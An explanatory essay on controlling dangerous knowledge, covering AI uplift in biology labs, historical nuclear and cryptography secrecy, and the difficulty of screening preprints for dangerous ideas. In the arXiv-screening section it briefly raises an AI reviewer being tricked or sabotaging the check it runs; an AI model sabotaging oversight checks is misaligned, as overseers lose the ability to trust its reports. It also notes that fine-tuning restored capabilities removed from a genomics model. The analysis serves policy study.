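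Both sides of the dispute can cite these results. Only nine of 153 people finished, although the researchers supplied the laboratory and simplified some of the work. But that is about one beginner in seventeen after only eight weeks, and over half of those without AI learned to keep cells alive, which the researchers had expected to be hard because scientists usually learn it from a mentor. Hong and colleagues warn that even the nine who finished did the steps as separate exercises and never had to set up a laboratory or carry out a whole project.

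A later reanalysis suggests that participants' lack of lab skill was not the only problem. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' chats and notebooks for a task that began with choosing materials, a step that could be done entirely on a computer. Originally, 56 people in the LLM group appeared to have chosen correctly, of whom only 12 (21 per cent) then succeeded at the bench. The notebooks showed that just 29 had used the right materials and the right method, so the success rate among those who had was 41 per cent. Those 29 may have been the more capable participants, so the rest would not necessarily have done as well with better advice. But the LLMs had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

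The participants mostly used Anthropic's Claude 4 models, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's models from before GPT-5, which was available only for the last two weeks of the trial. Those models are now more than a year old and several generations behind, so the trial is weak evidence about what a novice could do with a model from late 2026.

### Strong on screen, less certain at the bench

AI looks much more capable on tasks that involve no physical lab work. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks specialists' questions about experiments that have gone wrong, Chan and colleagues cite a score of 43.8 per cent for the leading model when the test came out. Virologists answering questions in their own specialties scored 22.1 per cent. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model a score of 57.4 per cent. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use,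 In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that, across eight sets of computer-based tasks, novices with LLMs were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and in some cases beat experts.

A good score on such a test doesn't mean that someone could do the experiment. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the virology test does not directly measure "successful laboratory execution" or how much a model improves a user's work. Planning an experiment is also harder than answering questions about one. In a separate virology planning trial, people assisted by Mythos Preview still made an average of 4.3 critical errors each, down from 6.6 with an earlier Claude model.

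Anthropic's risk assessments distinguish between known weapons and new ones. The company first added extra protections with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education make such weapons. Opus 4 was among the models in the novice trial, which found no significant benefit, so that decision may have been more cautious than necessary. But Anthropic went further when it released Claude Fable 5.1, judging that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, though it could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

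Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reaches the same conclusion on both points. The second conclusion is becoming less certain. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic called it "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. These are Anthropic's assessments of its own products, and they rest largely on tests and written plans.

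### What should a watcher watch?

If tacit knowledge is the barrier, a watcher would learn more from tracking who trains people, who hires them, and who has access to a suitable laboratory than from reading manuscripts. How well that works depends on which skill is scarce. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, according to a count cited by Jia and colleagues. If a few weeks of practice are enough, there are far too many people to watch. If the work requires expert judgment developed over years, the list is short, but nearly everyone on it has a good reason for having the skill. Chan and colleagues add that insiders can get around many of the usual checks because they have authorized access.

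If AI systems can supply the skill, access to them becomes the main thing to monitor. Anthropic already sells one model in two forms (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while biomedical organizations must apply for Mythos. Such safeguards also block legitimate work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut blocked biology requests by about 85 per cent because too many of them were harmless, but still barred areas such as virology.

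Vetting can also fail because the people with the most to gain may have good credentials. According to *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026), the users Anthropic caught seeking help with potentially dangerous biology included scientists and state-backed research groups. They would have needed less help with laboratory basics than the novices in the trial. To catch such users, a company has to look at what its customers ask as well as who they are.

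Controlling access also fails once a capable model is free to download. A survey of 57 leading AI tools for biology, cited by Chan and colleagues, found that 61.5 per cent of those rated potentially dangerous were fully open source. Leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data offers only partial protection. The developers of Evo 2, a model that works with genomes, excluded viruses that infect humans, but other researchers restored some of the missing ability by training the model further.

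Automated laboratories could change what there is to monitor. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a system in Shanghai whose AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments. Its users need less practical skill, but people still had to build the laboratory, restock it and fix some of its breakdowns. So far it has worked only with DNA and RNA, not living cells. If laboratories like this become common, much of the skill that people now supply will be built into machines, which inspectors could visit because they have an owner and an address.

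## Can a dangerous idea be recognized before its consequences are known?

Monitoring research helps only if the monitors can tell a dangerous idea from a harmless one before it spreads. This is easy in Bostrom's thought experiment about easily made nuclear weapons, where a fictional Leo Szilard sees the danger at once. The real Szilard also saw the danger early, but he was wrong about how a chain reaction would work. Other physicists had split uranium atoms without realizing it, and they saw no danger.

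### Forty years of forecasts

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, said that anyone who expected to use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal" was "talking moonshine". Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) show in *Nuclear Fission* that Rutherford was hedging, although people often cite the remark as a failure of foresight. The accelerators of the time used far more energy than they released, since only about one proton in a hundred million split a nucleus. Around 1930 he had privately told a senior British defense official that such experiments might someday matter to defense. In 1936 he said publicly that slow neutrons might open up new possibilities, if someone could produce them using little energy.

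Other eminent scientists made widely differing forecasts. Frederick Soddy warned in 1903 that the earth might be a storehouse of explosives waiting for a detonator. Robert Millikan thought the creator had made nature foolproof. Niels Bohr said in 1936 that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote the goal seemed. The Soviet theorist Lev Landau came closest in 1934, when he said that everything depended on finding a neutron-triggered reaction that released more neutrons. A government that consulted the experts in the mid-1930s would have had no good way to choose among their forecasts.

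Szilard thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933 and applied for a patent the next year. According to the historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), he persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, warning of explosives thousands of times more powerful than ordinary bombs. But the patent's main example, a reaction between carbon and beryllium, relied on a particle nobody had observed and would not have worked. Physicists who dismissed the idea were right on the evidence they had. Szilard also proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves, and he predicted that people would call this premature until it was too late.

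In 1934, Enrico Fermi's group in Rome fired neutrons at uranium and thought it was making heavier elements, but some of the atoms were splitting. Laboratories in Berlin and Paris studied the products for years before Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann identified one of them as barium in December 1938. A censor looking for bomb research in 1935 would have stopped Szilard's useless patent and missed Fermi's papers on experiments that had split uranium atoms.

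### Szilard asks for silence

When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard asked Fermi, who had moved to Columbia University, to keep quiet about work on it. Fermi answered "Nuts!" He told a colleague that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, meaning 10 per cent, according to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website If Anyone Builds It. Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst, and better physics alone would not have settled their disagreement.

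In February Szilard warned Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that physicists might have to stop publishing, and promised to cable if they agreed on anything. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March Joliot-Curie's team published evidence that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had found the same thing but asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold their papers. At the end of March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a fuller plan. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Leading British physicists agreed, and so did Bohr, though he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

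Joliot-Curie refused to withhold his results. Weart found that he believed in open science, feared losing credit and funding to people who did publish, and doubted that manuscripts passing among four countries would stay out of Germany. An erroneous American news release had also made it seem that a Washington laboratory had announced his result first. He and his colleagues did not expect a bomb for many years, and they were right about the kind people then imagined, which would have needed tons of natural uranium. Nobody had yet discovered plutonium or seriously considered separating out enough of the rare isotope uranium-235 for a bomb.

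In April the French team published an estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. It prompted scientists in Germany to write to two ministries, and official research programs followed in Germany and Britain.

American physicists went on publishing for another year. In June 1940, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin used his seat on a scientific committee to ask journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His subcommittee decided which to hold back. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, calls the arrangement "very successful" and stresses that it was voluntary. The withheld papers appeared in 1946, according to APS News (2024).

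Breit had advantages that a reviewer in 1934 would have lacked. Scientists were willing to cooperate because France was falling to the German army. Nearly all important American physics papers passed through one editor, and physicists by then knew what to look for. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper on turning ordinary uranium into a new element that would undergo fission. Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realizing it, and Szilard persuaded him to withhold the paper. But in June the *Physical Review* still printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who had carried out the first step of that route without seeing any connection with fission.

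In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that nobody in Britain, America or Germany had published anything about fission for two years. He concluded from the silence that these countries must be working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so, according to the Linda Hall Library.

### Did the secret about graphite matter?

Historians disagree about whether the most famous of these secrets made any difference. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few, so graphite, a form of carbon, might work. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the measurement, but he kept it secret after George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, took Szilard's side. German scientists concluded from their own measurements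 that carbon would not work and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart therefore thought that publishing the American measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) argue that the Germans rejected graphite for good reasons. They used modern data to recalculate Walther Bothe's experiment of January 1941 and found that his figure for how strongly the graphite absorbed neutrons was about 20 per cent too high, because he had used a wrong value for how carbon scatters them. Fermi had used the same wrong value. But Bothe's graphite did contain more boron, which absorbs neutrons, than any that Fermi considered. Another German physicist detected the boron within months. The German army also noted it in a 1942 review, but judged that making purer carbon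 was practically impossible. Coke, the raw material for graphite, was also scarce because the steel industry needed it. The Americans found an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania and had the authority to take over a manufacturer's production.

If that is right, Germany mainly lacked a material, and Fermi's number would have helped it less than Weart supposed. The number might still have encouraged German physicists to look harder for pure carbon in 1940, before the army lost interest. Few cases of scientific secrecy have left so many documents, yet it is still unclear what secrecy achieved in this one, and a reviewer would have had to judge that in advance.

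### A virus and a translation paper

In 2001 Australian researchers reported that they had accidentally made the mousepox virus much more lethal while trying to develop a contraceptive to control mouse plagues. The altered virus killed mice that were naturally resistant to mousepox, and even some that had been vaccinated. People worried that someone might do the same to a human virus. A reviewer who read the original research plan would have seen a pest-control project. Two other Australian scientists, Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs, later argued that earlier studies had made the result predictable. Even if they were right, the specialists who did the experiment didn't expect it.

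The importance of the Transformer, unlike that of the mousepox result, was easy to miss even in the finished paper. *Attention Is All You Need*, published by researchers at Google in 2017, mostly describes experiments in translating English into German and French. In English-to-German translation, the new design beat the best previous systems by about two points on a standard 100-point scale. Its inventors planned to try it on images, audio and video too, but the paper doesn't describe a machine that can write software or give advice about a virus. Researchers later produced those abilities by training much larger Transformers on general text and teaching them to follow instructions. OpenAI built its first GPT model on the design within a year, so some specialists saw its promise quickly, but by then anyone could read the paper.

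### What a reviewer cannot see

An idea may not become dangerous until other people add to it. Weart lists nine discoveries that together led to the atomic bomb, and stresses that none of them showed how to build one. The first was artificial radioactivity in 1934. A reviewer would have had to foresee most of the other eight to see a reason to block it, and blocking it would also have stopped a discovery with many uses in medicine.

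Individually harmless papers can also be dangerous together. A physicist could learn more from Turner's paper and the Berkeley letter together than from either alone, so a reviewer has to compare each new paper with all earlier work, both published and withheld. Secrecy makes this harder for authors, who can't spot links to papers they aren't allowed to read. An AI system that has read the whole literature, including the secret papers, might do better than any human committee.

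In AI research, small experiments can lead a reviewer to underestimate some ideas and overestimate others. They understate the value of ideas such as the Transformer, whose advantage grows with scale. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites engineers who report that many ideas work well in small tests and then fail in large ones. To be certain about an idea, a reviewer might have to run the large experiment, which could itself produce the system that the review was supposed to prevent.

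A reviewer can't judge an idea without learning it. Breit usually sent each doubtful paper to every member of his subcommittee. That did little harm in 1940, since several of them were helping the American uranium project anyway. Today many of the people best able to judge a new training method work for companies that would like to use it. A government could employ its own experts, but each would learn the most dangerous ideas in the field and could leak them or take them to another employer.

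### Can anyone predict which ideas will work?

Before judging whether an idea is dangerous, a reviewer usually has to judge whether it works. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people can do this. Twenty-five specialists in language processing saw pairs of competing ideas from published AI papers, with the results removed, and predicted which idea had done better on a set of standard tests. Each of the 45 pairs went to five specialists who knew the area.

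The majority view of the five specialists was right 48.9 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Even the best specialist on each topic, chosen after the results were known, averaged only 60 per cent. Individuals agreed with the group's majority 75 per cent of the time, but this is weak evidence of consensus, because five people flipping coins would agree with their own majority about 69 per cent of the time.

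Ordinary AI models of that time also did no better than chance, but a version of GPT-4.1 that Wen and colleagues had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs got 29 of the 45 pairs right (64.4 per cent). The specialists got 22 right, and with so few pairs the gap could partly be luck. The model was right 77 per cent of the time on a larger set of 1,585 pairs and 63.6 per cent of the time on a small set of unpublished ideas. Other researchers are assembling more training data of this kind, including 11,488 pairs in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026).

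Newer models predict the results of experiments better when they can consult records of past ones. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, mostly used Claude Opus 5 to predict how much various changes would improve an AI system. They scored its rankings of the changes on a scale where 0 means no relation to the real order and 1 means a perfect match. Across five kinds of research, it averaged 0.51 without records and 0.77 with records of earlier experiments of the same kind. When they compared 13 models on one task, the weakest model with records beat the strongest without them.

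A company with years of private experiments could therefore probably recognize a good idea sooner than an inspector who sees only published experiments. But six of the nine research settings that Wang and colleagues studied used models with fewer than 200 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards, so their results don't show whether an AI reviewer could spot an idea that works only at large scale.

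Predicting danger is harder to test, because there is no agreed measure of danger to check predictions against. A method's quality does not determine how dangerous it is, and even a mediocre method may be dangerous in the wrong hands. Expert opinion can also change quickly. The US government's biosecurity advisers opposed full publication of two papers on H5N1 bird flu, then reversed themselves within months.

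### Screening a month of papers

Even a reviewer with good judgment would struggle with the number of papers. Researchers, mostly in physics, mathematics and computer science, post papers on the server arXiv before journals have reviewed them. The server received a record 42,152 submissions in October 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Suppose 4 of them were dangerous, and a screen could catch 90 per cent of dangerous papers while wrongly flagging only 1 per cent of harmless ones.

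On average, the screen would catch 3.6 dangerous papers and wrongly flag about 420 harmless ones. Only one flagged paper in 118 would be dangerous, because harmless papers outnumber dangerous ones by more than 10,000 to one. If an expert needed a day to check each flagged paper, checking them all would take about 20 people working full time. For at least half of the flagged papers to be dangerous, the screen could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless paper in 11,700.

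An AI system could do the first reading of all October's submissions for little money. Wen and colleagues' specialists took about nine minutes over each pair of short summaries, and at nine minutes a paper, the same work would keep 40 people busy all month. The AI system could also recheck the papers it flagged. If the second check were as accurate as the first and made independent mistakes, it would cut the false alarms from about 420 to 4 and still catch 3.2 of the 4 dangerous papers. But two AI models' mistakes are unlikely to be independent, since the models learn from much the same literature. An author might also write a paper to mislead them. Scher similarly worries that someone might trick an AI that reviews research code, or that the AI might sabotage the check itself.

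Adding the second check would also raise the number of dangerous papers missed each year from about five to about nine. That might be tolerable for a weapon that takes many steps to build, because delaying most of the papers on it could still slow someone down. But if a single paper were enough for a catastrophe, screening would have to catch every one.

The assumed 90 per cent is the least certain number in the example. Measuring it would require a large set of papers already known to be dangerous, including ones that looked harmless when they appeared. The available examples are mostly dangers that people eventually recognized. A screen trained on them might be good at finding papers like the mousepox study but miss those like the Transformer paper, which looked harmless when it was published.

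AI-written papers add to the number that must be screened. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that monthly submissions to arXiv nearly doubled between September 2024 and September 2026, from 20,569 to 40,363, partly because of AI tools. The September 2026 papers also produced almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. On 1 October, arXiv began limiting how many papers each person may submit, but the total rose again that month. Applying the same screen to twice as many harmless papers produces twice as many false alarms, even if the number of dangerous papers stays the same.

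AI writing may also remove a source of warnings, the author's own doubts. Turner sent his paper to Szilard because he wondered whether he should publish it. Someone who has an AI system produce a dozen papers may not understand them well enough to ask that question. Breit's committee depended on authors and editors who were willing to wait, but an author who understands a paper and disagrees with the reviewer can now post it on another website within minutes.

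## What happened when governments made ideas secret by law?

A government can take away an author's choice about whether to publish by making disclosure a crime. The United States has done this most thoroughly with nuclear technology. It also has a law for keeping patent applications secret, and in the 1970s its codebreaking agency looked for ways to control what mathematicians published about cryptography, the science of codes.

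### Secret from the moment anyone thinks of it

In December 1945 Senator Brien McMahon introduced an atomic energy bill that promised "free dissemination" of basic science. After news broke of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada, McMahon's committee retitled the bill's section on information from "Dissemination" to "Control" and gave up trying to separate basic science from technical know-how, according to *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a report by the House Committee on Government Operations.

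The resulting Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data. It covered all data about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, except what the new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) chose to release. A second act in 1954 gave private companies access to some of this information but hardly changed the definition. Under that act, anyone who disclosed Restricted Data intending to injure the United States could face life imprisonment or death.

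Ordinarily, government information is classified only after an official decides that it needs protecting. President Carter's 1978 order on classification barred officials from classifying private research if the researchers had used no secret information and the government had acquired no rights in the work. Under the "born secret" doctrine, which grew out of the two atomic energy acts, by contrast, anything within the acts' definition is secret as soon as it exists, no matter who thought of it, and stays secret until an official releases it. A physicist who has never seen a government document could commit a crime by publishing her own calculation, if she had reason to believe it would harm the United States or help another country.

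Neither act contains the phrase, and for years the AEC avoided testing the idea on private citizens. In 1947 the Attorney General advised that Congress had probably meant to cover private work, but suggested an amendment to remove any doubt. Congress never passed one. This hardly mattered in the 1950s, because the companies that handled Restricted Data had signed AEC contracts or permits that bound them to secrecy. Then some companies wanted to develop centrifuges for enriching uranium, and by 1964 AEC staff had drafted a rule that explicitly covered people who had never worked on a government atomic project. In 2001 the Energy Department, which had inherited the AEC's powers, classified parts of a privately invented Australian laser enrichment method for uranium as Restricted Data.

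The senators behind the 1946 act did not expect secrecy to last. They warned in their report that "the book of nature is open to careful, painstaking readers the world over", and that the protection secrecy gave would weaken day by day.

### How long does rediscovery take?

In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, set out to learn how far a country could get toward a nuclear bomb without secret information. Four countries had nuclear weapons, and officials worried about an unknown number of others, the "Nth countries". For the Nth Country Experiment, managers picked two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, and asked them to design a bomb powerful enough to matter militarily. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

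According to the National Security Archive (2025), which published newly declassified records of the project, the three could read anything unclassified, including twenty years of open research on explosives, shock waves and reactors, and they had unclassified help with computing. They also knew that a bomb was possible, which the physicists at Los Alamos had not known for certain. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that no expert could tip them off by a facial expression. Because any design they produced would be born secret, they needed security clearances to work on their own ideas.

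The laboratory had expected the project to take a year, but it took three person-years of work over nearly three calendar years. The physicists chose the harder of the two types of bomb used in 1945, partly because they found the problem more appealing. A government in a hurry could have chosen the easier type and had a design sooner. Afterwards, James Frank, a veteran weapons designer, told the physicists that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", about the size of the one at Hiroshima.

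By the mid-1960s, then, secrecy about how to design a basic bomb added about three person-years of work for a capable country. That is a very small delay for a government, though it might be a long one for a criminal gang. Frank doubted that any three physicists could have done it, since these were in the top quarter of new American doctorates and Livermore had selected them for their ability to do independent research.

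The physicists did not have to make a bomb. The project's own estimates were about $60 million for the reactor and processing plants, plus several hundred staff and $10 million a year in running costs. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, points out on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2012) that designing a bomb on paper is far easier than producing the material, shaping the parts and assembling them without getting killed. The physicists also saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing one.

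### The Progressive publishes anyway

Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, tried to work out the principle of the hydrogen bomb for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin. He had little scientific training and no access to classified documents. He read encyclopedia articles and technical publications, toured weapons factories and questioned scientists until he could piece together an explanation. He wanted to show that secrecy kept citizens out of arguments about nuclear weapons and did little to stop other countries from building them.

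After the Energy Department saw the article, the government asked a federal court to block it. Its lawyers argued that the government could censor even public information once somebody had "drawn together, synthesized and collated" it into something dangerous. They did not accuse Morland of stealing anything. Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March 1979. The article contained concepts that he could not find in public sources, and he thought that Morland's skill in picking out and combining the relevant facts mattered even where those facts were public.

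The lawsuit helped spread the information the government wanted to hide. Officials normally refused to comment on articles like Morland's, so a reader could not tell a good guess from a bad one. This time the Secretary of Defense, Harold Brown, confirmed in an affidavit that the article was broadly correct about how the weapon worked.

In September 1979 a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case because there was no longer a secret to protect, and *The Progressive* published the article that November. The magazine and its co-defendants had spent about $250,000 on lawyers. Judge Warren had found the law neither too vague nor too broad. But neither he nor any higher court ruled directly on the born secret doctrine, so it is still undecided whether Congress may make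 a private person's own idea secret.

Even so, the Energy Department told Congress that the act had been "an effective legal mechanism." Representative Paul McCloskey asked the department's lawyer whether the real weapon was the threat of the law rather than the law itself. "That may very well be true in this case as in other cases," the lawyer replied, according to the House Committee on Government Operations. An untested law may deter more people than one that a court has narrowed or struck down, because a cautious scientist has to assume that it forbids everything it appears to forbid.

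### Cryptography leaves the secret agencies

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key cryptography removed that need. Anyone can lock a message with a key that the recipient has published, but only the recipient has the private key that unlocks it. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976. A year later, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman announced a practical system, now called RSA after their initials.

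Researchers at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had already discovered public-key cryptography in secret. James Ellis had the general idea by 1970, Clifford Cocks found what was essentially RSA in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found the equivalent of Diffie and Hellman's method of agreeing on a key in 1974. GCHQ kept all of this secret until 1997, but outsiders who knew nothing of the work repeated each step within two to six years.

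The US National Security Agency (NSA) did not want academics to publish cryptographic research. It worried that foreign governments might learn their codes were weak and replace them, and that academics might stumble on methods that protected American messages. In April 1977 two NSA officials told the National Science Foundation, which paid for much of the academic research, that a presidential directive gave their agency control of all cryptographic work. The foundation had already checked and learned that no such directive covered research. Someone on the NSA side remarked that they "would have to get a law passed".

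That July an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the professional society for electrical engineers, warning that its members might break the export laws by discussing their research with foreigners. A Senate committee later concluded that he had acted on his own. Stanford's lawyers took the risk seriously enough that Hellman presented his students' papers himself at a conference in October, while the students stood beside him.

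In 1978 the NSA had secrecy orders placed on two patent applications. One was for a cipher device by George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, and the other was for a voice scrambler invented by Carl Nicolai and three partners. Both orders attracted bad publicity, and the NSA withdrew them within months. Davida's material had already appeared in print. In Nicolai's case the NSA's reviewers had disagreed, and its director, Vice Admiral Bobby Inman, had decided to "err on the side of national security". Inman also said that nobody would have thought of a secrecy order if Davida had simply published in a journal. The law therefore applied to inventors who sought a patent but not to anyone who published the idea.

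Inman wanted powers over cryptography like the AEC's powers over nuclear research, but he preferred to negotiate first. In 1981, a study group of academics and officials recommended voluntary prior review. Authors would send their manuscripts to the NSA, which could ask for changes or a delay, and the authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. The House committee had already complained that the NSA was telling authors, in effect, "We'd rather you didn't publish this, but we can't tell you why." It had also found that the group's public members had not received a Justice Department opinion, then more than two years old, that the export rules for cryptographic research were unconstitutional where they required prior approval for ideas that private scientists had developed.

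The government could also influence research through funding. In 1980 the National Science Foundation offered Adleman funds for only part of a proposal, and the next day Inman phoned to say that the NSA wanted to pay for it. Adleman didn't want the NSA's money. He wondered what would happen to his grant if the agency tried to classify his results and he refused.

The export rules lasted longer than any of these efforts. They treated encryption software as a munition, so companies often sold foreigners versions with deliberately weak keys. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the State Department told him he would need an arms exporter's license. He sued in 1995. A district judge held that source code is speech and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. In 1999 a federal appeals panel agreed,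 two to one, but the full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case.

As in the *Progressive* case, the government changed its position before a higher court could settle whether its restrictions were constitutional. From January 2000, Americans could post encryption source code publicly after notifying the authorities, and companies could export most consumer products with strong encryption after a single review. In a separate case that year, an appeals court held that source code is protected speech but did not decide whether the new rules were constitutional. A court dismissed Bernstein's case in 2003, also without deciding that question.

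### Secrecy orders on patents

The law applied to Davida and Nicolai was the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. If the head of a defense agency believes that publishing an invention would harm national security, the patent office must order the applicant to keep it secret, though the office can question the request. An order lasts a year, and the agency can renew it indefinitely. An inventor who discloses the idea anyway risks prison and loses the right to a patent.

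About as many secrecy orders were in force in the early 2020s (about 6,000) as at the end of 1958 (6,149), though the number had dropped to 4,109 by the start of 1978. Financial Advisor reports that the patent office issued 95 new orders in 2015, or one for every 6,628 applications. Most covered work that large companies had done for the military, and a contractor may even welcome an order that keeps its work secret from rivals. Only about a dozen orders a year go to private inventors, whom the military's patent board used to call "John Does".

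These inventors have little recourse. By 1980 no court had reviewed whether a secrecy order was justified, according to the House Committee on Government Operations. The act entitles inventors to compensation, but the Defense Department had received only 29 claims since 1945, roughly one for every thousand orders requested. Defense agencies argued that an invention meant only for the government had no other market, so a secrecy order could cause no damage.

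The committee also found orders that were no longer needed. One covered a patent application for radar-absorbing tiles. The Air Force declassified the tiles in 1970, after a manufacturer had accumulated 27,000 pounds of secret scrap, but the order stayed in force until 1975.

University research has more protection. In 1985 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), after officials had spent several years trying to restrict foreign scientists' access to conferences and laboratories. The directive covers fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. Under the directive, the results of such research should stay unrestricted as far as possible when it is federally funded and done at a university or laboratory. An agency that thinks some results are too dangerous to publish must classify them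 formally instead of imposing vaguer limits. Later administrations have reaffirmed the policy, but a directive cannot override a statute, so the born-secret rule and the Invention Secrecy Act still apply.

### Whom did secrecy delay?

Legal secrecy did not prevent any major power from obtaining nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union, with help from spies, tested a bomb in 1949, three years after the first Atomic Energy Act. Britain followed in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Complete American blueprints would probably have helped some of them move faster, but the Nth Country Experiment suggests that by the 1960s the blueprints would have saved little design work.

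The delay may have been longer for a group too small to hire good physicists, though nobody can count the people who might have built a bomb if the instructions had been public. But such a group would also have needed plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which governments guarded separately. The National Security Archive considers access to these materials the biggest barrier, though it accepts that weapon designs deserve special protection. Morland's article is a partial test of this view. It has been in print since 1979, and nobody has shown that any country used it to make a hydrogen bomb. If material was the main barrier, the secrecy that the government failed to preserve in that case had protected little.

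Cryptography had no such second barrier, since anyone with a computer could use a published method. Secrecy mostly delayed ordinary users. Foreign governments could hire mathematicians and read the same journals as everyone else, while people who bought American software abroad went without strong encryption for much of the 1990s. The NSA may have gained some valuable years of reading other countries' messages. Inman could not say publicly which codes the agency had broken, so outsiders can't judge whether the intelligence justified the restrictions.

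Secrecy worked best on people who already depended on the government. The AEC's contractors and GCHQ's mathematicians had signed agreements and stood to lose their jobs. Morland and Bernstein had not signed anything, and the law delayed them for months or years but did not suppress what they knew.

### Could the government classify AI mathematics?

In July 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said that he and his partner, Ben Horowitz, had argued to officials in the Biden White House that regulating AI as a technology might mean banning kinds of mathematics. By his account, which he called "verbatim", the officials answered that the government had classified whole areas of physics in the nuclear era, that this research had "vanished", and that the government would "classify any area of math that we think is leading in a bad direction" (Fortune, 2024).

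The evidence for this conversation is thin. Andreessen and Horowitz told the story while explaining why they were endorsing Donald Trump, and *Fortune* printed no reply from the White House. MRC Free Speech America (2026) reported that David Sacks, by then Trump's adviser on AI, called the account "True" in 2026, but he had been an investor rather than an official in the Biden years. TechCrunch reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, disputed Andreessen's description of the administration's meetings on AI, but Altman was denying a separate claim, that there was a plan to limit AI to a few companies. Someone may well have made a loose remark about nuclear secrecy, but there is no sign it became policy. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report their largest training runs and did not classify any research.

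The remark was also historically wrong, because physics did not vanish. By August 1948 the AEC had lifted its restrictions on all mathematics, and on physics and biology that did not involve fission, weapons or the heaviest elements. It kept secret only a fairly narrow body of engineering and data about bombs and their materials.

The government would need a new statute to do the same to AI. The born-secret rule covers only nuclear subjects, and ordinary classification does not normally cover ideas that private people develop without secret information. The closest precedent is cryptography, which is also mathematics. The House committee found "no shred of evidence" that private ideas in that field were born classified. A new law would face the constitutional questions that the *Progressive* and Bernstein cases left open.

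Contracts would be an easier route. In the 1950s the AEC controlled private companies mainly by attaching conditions to work and information the companies wanted, and a government that buys a lot from AI companies could do the same. AI companies already hide their best methods from competitors, so they might not object much. Academics and developers of open models would be harder to bind because they have less to gain from such contracts.

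Some people who fear superintelligence want to stop dangerous research rather than hide it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. Member states would limit training compute and outlaw any research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. The Atomic Energy Commission, by contrast, kept designing bombs while stopping other people from reading about them.

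Classifying AI research could make such a treaty harder to reach. The proposal works only if each country can check that the others have no secret projects. If one country classified its AI research, its rivals would see the papers stop appearing and have no easy way to tell whether the work had halted or continued in secret. In 1942, Flyorov took a similar silence as a sign of a bomb project.

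## How well does oversight of risky biology research work?

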